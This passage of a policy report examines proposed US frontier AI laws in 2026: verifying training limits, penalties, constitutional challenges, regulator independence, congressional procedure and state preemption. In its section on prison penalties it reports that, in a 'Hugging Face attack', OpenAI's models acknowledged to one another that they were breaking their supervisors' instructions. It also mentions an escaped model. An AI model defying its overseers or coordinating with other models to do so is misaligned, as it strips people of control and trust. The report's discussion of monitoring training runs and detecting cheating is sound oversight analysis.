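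Officials would have to decide what to measure. The share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research is probably the easiest figure to check, but a company could relabel the work. A count of the tasks that models complete without human help would be more informative, though each company would count them differently. Companies may resist disclosing either figure. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power.

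### Research on verifying a limit

Most research on checking training limits concerns treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat and neither wants inspectors to see its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how countries could verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether safety test results are genuine. It concludes that many of the best technical tools don't work yet, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Checking limits within the United States is much easier, because the government could require such inspections by law.

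One way to check for a secret training run is to watch the connections between chips. In a large run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, whereas chips that serve users can work in much smaller groups. A device on the network cables could detect the difference or limit how much data passes between groups. But developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works today might not work in a few years.

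Another way is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data it used. An inspector picks some stretches of the training at random, reruns them on a trusted computer and checks that the results match. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, an inspector who reran 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Small differences between machines can make the results differ slightly even when the developer is honest, so the inspector needs to know how much difference to allow.

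Rerunning can only test work that the developer has declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors could measure the chips' electricity use and compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes all three methods in a six-layer plan. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. But they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that controls a data center could interfere with several at once. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined cheater. A treaty signed next year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, satellites and whistleblowers.

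### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Rules meant for a few AI developers can cover many other people. S. 5616 would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers of any size, including a student in Brazil renting a small web server. The bill called for privacy protections, but a better bill would apply only to customers who rented enough chips to train a large model.

AI companies worry more about their trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from the size and timing of a planned training run, and even more from the training methods that an inspector might see. To limit leaks under the FRONTIER Act, companies could require their annual compliance auditors to read documents on site without taking notes, and assessment reports sent to the government would be exempt from public records requests. These protections wouldn't stop hackers. The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 would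 have the Energy Department outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing. If Congress adopted such monitoring, it would create an especially valuable target for hackers.

Foreign buyers, by contrast, fear that a chip that reports its location might also report other data or let Washington shut it down remotely. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in chips it sold there, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none. A location check doesn't require a remote off switch, but a foreign government would need some way to confirm that the chip didn't have one. Otherwise, buyers may prefer chips from Huawei, which no American agency could track.

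Surveillance becomes harder to limit as the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If that requirement keeps halving every eight months, in four years a developer could use about 470 chips to train a model that now takes 30,000 chips of the same kind, in the same 96 days. Universities and ordinary businesses own clusters of that size. To keep finding everyone who could build such a model, the government would have to monitor thousands of organizations, most of which would have no interest in building one.

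## Would penalties deter violations, and would the courts uphold them?

Detecting unreported training runs changes a company's behavior only if getting caught has serious consequences. The main bills rely on daily fines, and two add prison terms.

| Bill | Violation | Penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5061 (Warner, July 2026) | Releasing a model without giving the NSA access first | At least $100,000 a day | Attorney General |
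| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Refusing to take part in testing, or releasing a model anyway | At least $1 million a day | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Operating without a current registration | $10,000 a day | Attorney General or participating states |
| | Breaking reporting, audit or assessment duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Attorney General or participating states |
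| | Defying a stop order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; if willful, up to 10 years in prison | Attorney General |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Breaking the ban or the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Federal prosecutors, for prison terms |

The two Senate bills set minimum fines with no maximum, while the FRONTIER Act mostly sets maximums. S. 2938 doesn't specify whether its fine is civil or criminal, or which court would impose it.

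### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. A company that just enters the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, averages about $1.67 billion a year, so the fine would take about 22 percent of its revenue. It would take 0.7 percent from a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, a year of fines would equal about 0.02 percent of its value.

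A penalty of $1 million a day probably would not hurt the largest companies when breaking the law is very profitable, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that it would. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over privacy violations, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, and its share price rose on the day the news broke.

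Deterrence depends on how much a company gains from a violation, how likely it is to get caught and how soon the government can stop it. If a company earns an extra $10 million a day by releasing a model without the required tests, and the government takes 90 days to stop it, the company gains $900 million. A fine of $1 million a day would come to $90 million, or $45 million on average if the company has a 50% chance of being caught. At those odds, the fine would have to be $20 million a day to cancel the gain. If the government could stop the release in three days, the company would gain only $30 million, so faster enforcement can deter violations as much as a larger fine.

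A company could gain even more by hiding an incident. If news of an escaped model would cut the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 1 percent, hiding it would save shareholders $17.5 billion, or about 48 years of fines at $1 million a day. The Attorney General could seek a larger penalty by counting several violations at once, but a judge might not agree with the count. Congress could instead tie the maximum penalty to revenue. Under the European AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the company with $50 billion in revenue.

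A more basic problem with Warner's July bill is that a company could apparently sell an untested model until it received notice of the violation, then comply and pay nothing. The U.S. Senate text of S. 5061 requires the Attorney General to give a violator seven days to withdraw the model and provide it to the NSA. A developer that had published its weights couldn't avoid the fine this way. The daily fine also runs until the company has obtained the NSA's security guidance, so it might keep growing because the agency was slow.

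### Court orders and prison

A court order can be more effective than a fine because a company can't treat it as a cost of doing business. If the company disobeys, the judge can keep raising the fines for contempt of court and can jail the people responsible. The House text of the FRONTIER Act would make these orders unusually easy to get. The Attorney General would have to show that someone had violated a stop order or was about to, but not that the harm would be irreparable, which courts normally require. An order works best when the model is still on the company's own computers.

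Prison is a personal threat to executives, who can't pass a prison term on to shareholders. The FRONTIER Act limits prison to people who willfully violate a stop order or willfully direct someone else to violate one. In the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, OpenAI's models acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. That wouldn't make anyone at OpenAI guilty, because a criminal court would look for intent in people.

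Congress could make it easier to hold executives responsible by requiring them to sign their company's safety reports. Since 2002, the chief executives of companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to certify their companies' financial statements, and a willfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would sign their reports, but no company executive would have to. If the rules are unclear, though, personal liability may lead careful people to turn down safety jobs or avoid putting their worries in writing.

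The Sanders and Casar bill would also allow prosecutors to seek a company's dissolution, but this would be a weaker deterrent if companies doubted that prosecutors would do it. Prosecutors might hesitate if millions of people, and perhaps the government itself, relied on the company's models. They have had reason for caution since Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2005, too late to save the firm.

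### Broad powers and unclear words

Companies would probably challenge any of these laws in court. They could first argue that Congress had handed its own lawmaking power to an agency, but this challenge would probably fail. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a program that lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decide how much phone companies pay to subsidize service. The FRONTIER Act's test, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is vague, but the Court has accepted standards as loose as "the public interest". However, three justices dissented in the 2025 case and want stricter limits.

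The major questions doctrine is a bigger threat to an agency that stretches its powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The FRONTIER Act clearly permits stopping a particular model, but its permission for a general halt is much less clear. An under secretary who used the phrase "circumstances mandating corrective action" to stop training across the industry would probably lose. A president who tried to pause AI under an old emergency statute would face the same objection, which gives supporters of a pause good reason to want a new law.

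Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves. For the previous 40 years, they had usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If copies of one model broke into two hospitals a week apart, a judge wouldn't have to accept the Commerce Department's view on whether that was a "single incident" under the FRONTIER Act, because that is a legal question. Judges still largely defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether the model could do it again. Congress can also authorize an agency to define a term, as the bill does when it tells the under secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification". Clear drafting can therefore remove much of the risk from *Loper Bright*.

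The Sanders and Casar bill is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it sets long prison terms for violating unclear rules. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause because nobody could reliably tell which crimes it covered. Defendants could raise the same objection to a ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, though the bill's list of six traits would help prosecutors in cases that plainly fit one of them.

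### Jury trials for fines

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil fines for fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury trial. Some lawyers expected the ruling to end most fines that agencies impose without going to court.

The Supreme Court limited *Jarkesy* in June 2026, when it ruled 8 to 1 against AT&T and Verizon, which the FCC had fined. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. An agency may assess a fine without a jury if the company doesn't have to pay until it has had a completely new jury trial, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, noting that the companies had believed in good faith that they had to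 pay. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the statute.

The FRONTIER Act should easily survive a challenge under *Jarkesy*, because the Attorney General or a state would have to sue in court to collect a fine. S. 2938 is riskier, because a company could invoke *Jarkesy* if the Energy Department imposed the fine itself and required immediate payment. A jury trial would raise another problem, since the tests under that bill are classified and jurors don't normally have security clearances.

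Fines will usually come long after the violation because a jury trial takes time. Stop orders avoid this delay because, unlike fines, they don't require a jury trial. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately and hold the hearing afterward. The case is a close precedent for a provisional stop order against an AI model.

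The bill goes further than that precedent by barring a company that defied a final order from arguing in the enforcement case that the order was unlawful. It would also make most challenges to a provisional order wait for a final one. Read literally, the bill could send an executive to prison for violating an order that no judge had reviewed on its merits. The Court allowed something similar for price controls during the Second World War, but today's justices might well object. Congress could avoid the problem without giving up much by letting criminal defendants challenge the order.

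### Speech, code and model weights

Several appeals courts have held that computer code is speech under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a court ruled this way on encryption software that a professor wanted to publish online. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

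Model weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers read one another's code but nobody can learn much from reading hundreds of billions of weights. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether weights are speech. In 2025, the Florida judge in the Character.AI case wasn't ready to hold that even a chatbot's answers were speech. A law against running a model that can attack power grids would probably survive, since it regulates what the model does. A law that required permission to publish any large model's weights would face a much stronger challenge, because courts are especially suspicious of restrictions imposed before publication. The challenge would be stronger still if officials judged models by their answers to political questions.

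Companies could also challenge rules that make them publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. A developer could likewise argue that its view of catastrophic risk is a contested opinion. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts, so incident reporting should survive a challenge. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety frameworks, Congress could ask for the same documents in confidence, but outsiders could no longer check them.

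### Compensation for secrets and halted projects

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The Court said that disclosing data submitted under a promise of secrecy could be a taking, but that a company which knew its data might become public had accepted that risk in exchange for permission to sell its product. In 2015, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, noting that they are not dangerous like pesticides. Government lawyers would presumably argue that the reasoning does apply to frontier models because they, like pesticides, can be dangerous.

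Giving model weights to federal testers in confidence probably isn't a taking, because the company keeps its secret. If the testers leaked the weights, the company might have a very large claim, which is another reason for S. 2938 to include rules on storage. The FRONTIER Act is safer because it lets companies remove trade secrets from published reports.

A company forced to stop a project would have a weaker case. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners sought compensation for a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe. The Court held that a temporary ban isn't automatically a taking, and that judges should weigh its length, its cost and what owners could reasonably have expected. It also suggested that bans lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism. The data center moratorium has no end date, so an owner with a half-finished site might eventually win. To defend the destruction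 of a dangerous model, the government could cite old cases that let states close breweries and cut down diseased trees without paying the owners. A company that won any of these claims would get money, but the law would stay in force.

### What "independent" can mean now

People who want an independent AI regulator may want it to be independent of the industry, the president, or both. Conflict-of-interest rules can help separate it from the industry. Independence from the president has been much harder to secure since June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the FTC for any reason. Trump had dismissed both of its Democrats. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had let Congress protect such officials from being fired at will.

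The Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, which the president must control. An AI regulator would probably do all three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can't protect the members of any commission with such powers from being fired at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. By the Research Service's account, the Court upheld its governors' protections the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the governor hadn't had a chance to argue her case. Neither reading helps an AI commission much, because the Court tied the Fed's special position to a banking tradition dating to the 1790s.

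Congress could still create a commission whose members are protected from removal by the president, but courts usually strike down only the protection and leave the agency's powers in place. The president would then control a powerful regulator that Congress meant to be independent. The Research Service notes, citing Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion, that a later Congress might need enough votes to override a veto if it wanted those powers back. To avoid this, Congress could write into the law that the agency's powers lapse if courts strike down the protection.

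Congress can still choose among several structures. An office inside the Commerce Department, as in the FRONTIER Act, can act quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. But the secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote and could issue or refuse a stop order against the under secretary's advice. The department also promotes American business, so it may be reluctant to stop a leading exporter's model.

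A commission of several members would have to debate and vote, and its minority could publish dissents. The Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority for a commission to act. With five members and a four-vote rule, a president's three appointees couldn't punish a company by themselves. But a president could fire the other two and leave too few members to act. That would protect companies from abuse but also prevent a stop order in an emergency.

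The cabinet department in Sanders and Casar's plan would have the most political weight but the least independence from the White House, because its secretary would answer directly to the president. Its expert advisory board could embarrass the secretary by disagreeing in public but apparently couldn't overrule the secretary's decisions.

Some oversight bodies might be more independent of the president if they had less power. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who only investigate and report from being fired by the president. A board that examined AI accidents and published its findings, without fining anyone, might qualify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed with the industry a model resembling FINRA, a private body that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.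 The president can't fire FINRA's staff, but the industry it polices pays for it. In 2024, an appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision.

A president would have less power over state attorneys general than over the FRONTIER Act's other enforcers. States that opted in could sue companies over missing reports and audits even if the federal government did nothing, though they couldn't enforce a stop order. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the states' cases would have to wait, and a lenient federal settlement might end them.

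## Committee jurisdiction, voting rules and state laws in Congress

Careful drafting can answer many of these constitutional objections, but courts will hear them only if a bill becomes law. For that, a bill normally needs a committee willing to take it up, 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will sign it. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but that the process might not be quick. Many Republicans want Congress to limit state AI laws in exchange for new federal rules, but most Democrats don't.

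### Why no single committee is in charge

Congress divides its work among committees by subject and federal agency, and most of those divisions long predate frontier AI models. An AI safety bill can easily involve Commerce Department testers, Energy Department laboratories, spy agencies and criminal courts. The table simplifies the committee guide in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025).

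| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and technical standards | Commerce | Science; Energy and Commerce |
| National laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science; Energy and Commerce |
| Chip export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Testing by the NSA | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Protecting critical infrastructure from hackers | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
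| Federal prosecutions and courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |

The Senate normally sends a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would have the Energy Department run the tests, but it went to the Commerce Committee, not the committee that oversees the department's laboratories. Neither sponsor sits on Commerce. Solender reported that in September they pressed congressional leaders, who decide what reaches the floor, for a vote on the bill.

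The House can send one bill to several committees. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, Space, and Technology, for a period the Speaker would decide, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. Each committee considers only the parts within its jurisdiction. Obernolte chairs the Science subcommittee that covers technical standards, but Energy and Commerce has the main referral, so his chairmanship gives him only limited control over his own bill.

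A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and usually chooses the version that members will amend. Most bills that die in committee die because the chair never schedules them. Cruz, who has chaired Senate Commerce since January 2025, called standards a "code word for regulation" at a hearing that May, according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*. Maria Cantwell, whose plan for frontier AI is much stricter, is in line to replace him in January.

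Chairs also influence bills that their committees don't lead. The three chip measures couldn't go into this year's defense bill until Tim Scott, who chairs Banking, had approved them.

A bill can reach the floor even if a committee chair refuses to advance it. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition. In the Senate, the majority leader can bring up a bill that no committee has approved. Members use these methods sparingly, partly because they will need the chair's help with other bills.

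Dividing the work has some advantages. The Intelligence Committee already has staff with security clearances, and one hostile chair can't block every AI bill. But members tend to give new work to agencies they know, which may be why Warner, vice chair of Intelligence, chose the NSA to do the testing in his July bill. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, expected each committee to work out how AI affected its own area, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Three years later, Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier models, though disagreement over what the law should require probably mattered more than the committee system.

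### Proposals for a new committee

Senate Democrats are debating how to move faster on AI in the next Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Their proposals differ mainly in whether a new committee could send its own bills to the floor.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants the Senate to consider a select committee, one set up for a particular purpose, to keep attention on AI. He suggested it in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The committee would "complement" the existing ones, but he doesn't specify in the letter whether it could approve legislation.

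Two other Democrats had asked for a bipartisan select committee in September. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with AI, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a committee with subpoena power that would recommend legislation, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. The existing committees would presumably still decide what to do with those recommendations.

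Van Hollen has proposed a joint committee, with members from both chambers. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, also favors one, to deal with automated AI research. Elissa Slotkin wants the most powerful version, a bipartisan joint committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry" (Slotkin, 2026). Only the two full chambers can pass laws, but her committee could send finished bills to both, which none of today's joint committees can do.

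Newsweek reported that George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that can organize briefings and gather support for a bill, but can't issue subpoenas or approve legislation. It is the only one of these bodies that its founders can create without a vote.

Committee leaders from both parties, including Cruz and Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, have objected to a new committee. They have an interest in the outcome, because a committee that could write AI laws would take work from existing ones. But there are also good practical reasons to hesitate. A new committee needs staff, rules and members, and one that can only recommend bills adds a stage to the process. Opponents in the Senate could also filibuster the resolution creating it.

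A committee without legislative power can still be useful if other committees cooperate. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023, can investigate and recommend but can't approve bills. In March 2024, its leaders introduced a bill to force the sale of TikTok. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0, the House passed it eight days after it was introduced, and it became law in April. The case suggests that agreement among members matters more than which committee holds the hearings.

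### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. The committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and later regulated nuclear power.

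The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was unusually powerful for a joint committee. Its members could send the same bill to both chambers, and they usually negotiated the compromise when the chambers passed different versions. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so its members learned secrets that few others in Congress knew. The AEC also had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait a set number of days before they could take effect.

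Most other members of Congress deferred to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy because they couldn't check its judgment. The committee came to strongly promote nuclear power as well as oversee it, and by the early 1970s critics thought it paid too little attention to safety and the environment. In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into a safety regulator and an energy research agency. Several of the committee's senior senators retired or lost their seats in 1976. In January 1977, the House transferred the committee's power over legislation to several standing committees, and Congress abolished the joint committee later that year.

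An AI committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could develop expertise, and one bill could move through both chambers much faster. But AI companies would need to win over only a small group of people, who might come to see the industry's success as their own. Short terms for members would reduce that risk but also limit their expertise somewhat. The original committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which controlled nearly all nuclear work in its early years. Private companies develop frontier AI models, and no agency has the AEC's knowledge or authority, so an AI committee would have to rely on subpoenas until Congress created a strong regulator.

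### The objection on September 29

The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent in minutes, without waiting for a committee or holding a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Senators mostly use this procedure for uncontroversial business, but sometimes they use it to make an opponent block a popular bill in public.

Senator John Kennedy planned to try this on September 16 with his bill for an AI kill switch controlled by the companies. He thought a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely to pass afterward (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). His bill didn't become law.

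On September 29, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his second bill, which would create an AI Safety Board. Cruz's objection was enough to stop it. Warner considered the bill a bare minimum, while Cruz thought it gave officials too much authority and preferred to give judges a role. Belmore reported that Warner promised to keep pushing.

Cruz had a reasonable concern about unchecked officials. Whatever the bill's merits, it was also fair to object on procedural grounds, because the bill would have created a new regulator without giving senators a chance to amend it. But judges can't replace testers, because a court can decide whether an agency was right to block a model only after someone has examined the model. Congress could provide for both testing and court review, as the FRONTIER Act does by letting a company challenge a final stop order in court.

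Warner made his attempt on the same day Trump signed the White House accord with the AI companies, so opponents of a law could point to promises the companies had just made. The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were also failing. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported on September 11 that the senators disagreed about how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of Warner's attempt that it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the election.

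### Sixty votes and a veto

After an objection, the majority leader can still schedule a bill for debate, but opponents can prolong the debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats next year. If all 56 supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republicans to end debate.

A simple majority of senators could change the 60-vote rule, but majorities have hesitated because the other party would benefit later. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, already needs only a majority. It probably wouldn't work for licensing or stop orders because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Money for CAISI's testers would be easier to include.

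The president can veto a bill that Congress passes. Trump remained opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, supporters would need 11 Republicans to override a veto, instead of the four needed to end a filibuster.

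Sponsors can avoid some of these problems by attaching their proposals to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. The president and most members want the bill's military spending, so they may accept provisions that would fail alone. Congress put the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law this way in December 2024. But the leaders negotiating the bill generally leave out anything that might lose votes, so the bill is better suited to a small testing program than to a pause.

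Trump has been willing to veto even a defense bill. In December 2020, he vetoed one partly because it didn't repeal a law protecting online platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, two days before its term ended, in the only override of his first term.

Every pending bill will again lapse on January 3, however far it got. Even Obernolte's CAISI bill, which has already cleared a House committee, would need a new number, a new referral and another committee vote. Sponsors can reuse their text and what they learned from hearings. Starting again in January might help a bill that a hostile committee chair has blocked.

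### Preemption as the main bargain

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state AI laws, either expressly or by passing a statute that conflicts with them. It can let states exceed a federal minimum or hold them to a single national rule. AI companies would face fewer sets of rules in return for accepting federal oversight, and some Republicans who dislike new regulators might accept one that also limited California's AI laws.

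Early attempts offered the states and their supporters much less. In 2025, Cruz tried to pause state AI regulation through a reconciliation bill, using federal broadband money to pressure states. The House had already passed a ten-year ban. Startups supported Cruz's provision because complying with differing state rules had become "a complete barrier to entry", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. But there was no federal safety law to replace the state ones, and Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect their own states' laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

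Cruz made preemption part of his "light-touch" plan that September, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Republican opposition blocked another attempt later that year. Trump then signed the December 2025 order. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with "cumbersome" rules, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026).

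The order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier models. States could also challenge the grant conditions, because Congress controls federal spending. The threat of losing the money may still discourage a state that depends on it. Brian Schatz and five other Democratic senators introduced a bill to block the order, according to *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026), from Schatz's office, but Trump would presumably veto it.

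Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act draft was a more balanced deal. For three years, it would have overridden state and local laws specifically targeting AI model development. States could still have regulated how people use AI and applied their general laws, and people could still have sued under common law. In exchange, the draft required audits of large developers, protected whistleblowers and authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Representative Trahan's office.

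Many Democrats still thought the draft conceded too much. The House Democrats' commission on AI said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as split between seeking a compromise and holding out for sweeping rules.

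| Measure | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Displaces none directly; uses lawsuits and grant conditions against them |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Displaces laws specifically on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Displaces a narrower set of laws on frontier models |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
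| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

Over six months, sponsors reduced and then dropped preemption of state laws, the part of the bargain that appealed most to Republicans. The newer proposals are easier for Democrats to support, but they offer little to the Republicans whose votes sponsors need in the Senate. Sponsors may hope that fear of another incident will be enough to persuade them. Including preemption wouldn't guarantee Republican votes either. Cruz called it "an important priority of the president" but added, "We'll see where the votes are in Congress", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

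### One national rule or stricter state laws

The case for one national rule is strong for frontier models because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If California and New York required different safety designs, the company would have to meet both requirements or leave one state. In practice, a large state could set the rule for the whole country, although people elsewhere can't vote for its legislators. National security testing also needs classified knowledge that states don't have.

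The state measures passed so far impose a much smaller burden than that example suggests. California, New York and Illinois require similar safety frameworks, and a company can meet all three states' deadlines for incident reports by following the shortest one. The frontier laws put their main duties on large developers, so the cost to startups is a better argument against the many state laws on how businesses use AI.

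States have also acted while Congress hasn't. A state can try an audit requirement before the whole country adopts it, and other states can copy it if it works. State officials may enforce their own law when a president prefers not to enforce a federal one. Schatz argued that Congress shouldn't punish states for acting in the meantime. If Congress displaced state laws and then failed to fund a federal regulator, developers might face less oversight than they do now.

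A time limit like the one in the June draft gives states some protection, but Congress can extend temporary restrictions. In 1998, it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Licensed audits under the FRONTIER Act might not begin for a year and a half, so a three-year restriction on states that started on the day of passage could be half over by then.

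Congress could avoid that gap by leaving each state requirement in force until the matching federal one took effect. It could also preempt state law only where differences between states serve little purpose, for instance by setting one form and one deadline for incident reports. Companies would still face some duplication, but states could require audits stricter than the federal ones.

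## Industry money, elections and public opinion

Preemption divides the AI industry as well as Congress. The largest political group funded by AI investors wants one set of national rules in place of state laws, while Anthropic has funded a rival group that wants stricter rules.

### Where the companies stand

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and campaigns for light regulation of AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* also lists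 the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale as donors. Meta funds its own super PACs in Texas and California and shares another with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* puts Anthropic's gift at $20 million. The condition may have little effect on election spending, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

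Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before the governor signed it. Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, criticized the bill.

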